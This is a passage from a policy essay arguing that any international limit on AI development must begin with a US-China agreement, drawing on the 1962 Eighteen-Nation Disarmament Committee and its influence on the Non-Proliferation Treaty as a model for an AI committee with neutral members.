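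A two-power deal would pose a particular problem for Beijing. Xi has told developing countries that no single country should monopolize AI, and in July China submitted a paper to a UN meeting defending every country's right to choose its own path in digital technology, as Stanciuc reports. China has recruited 37 partners on those terms, so it would find it awkward to agree privately with Washington on what those partners may build. Washington would have to accept China as an equal, at least in this field, which is uncomfortable given Trump's wish to keep the American lead. Each government would also have to prefer a mutual limit to a race and believe that it could catch the other cheating in time.

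The rivals could leave much of the drafting of a universal treaty to others, but both would have to accept rules they had not written and give up some influence to countries without advanced AI. The current American government refuses these terms even for a panel of scientists. China accepts them more readily, though mainly in bodies that cannot restrict it.

Any limit on building AI therefore has to start with an agreement between the two powers. A universal treaty would miss most of the danger if they rejected it, while an agreement between them would slow the leading laboratories even if other countries resented it. The case for starting with the two powers is less clear for shared assessments, which lose little if one great power stays away and gain credibility from a wide membership.

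An institution that starts with two rival powers can still include other countries. From 1962, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee met in Geneva with American and Soviet co-chairs, seats for four allies on each side, and eight countries that belonged to neither bloc. France refused to take its seat, but the other members got three additions to the superpowers' draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: a promise to negotiate on disarmament, a review conference every five years, and a 25-year limit on the treaty's first term.

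A committee on AI could work the same way. The United States and China would chair it, and its members would include countries from Pax Silica and WAICO, along with enough independent countries to object when the two powers wrote rules that bound everyone but themselves. Brazil, Ethiopia and Burma were among the eight neutrals in 1962, and all three are now founding members of WAICO. If Washington sends its letter and makes countries choose a side, it will have fewer neutrals to invite.
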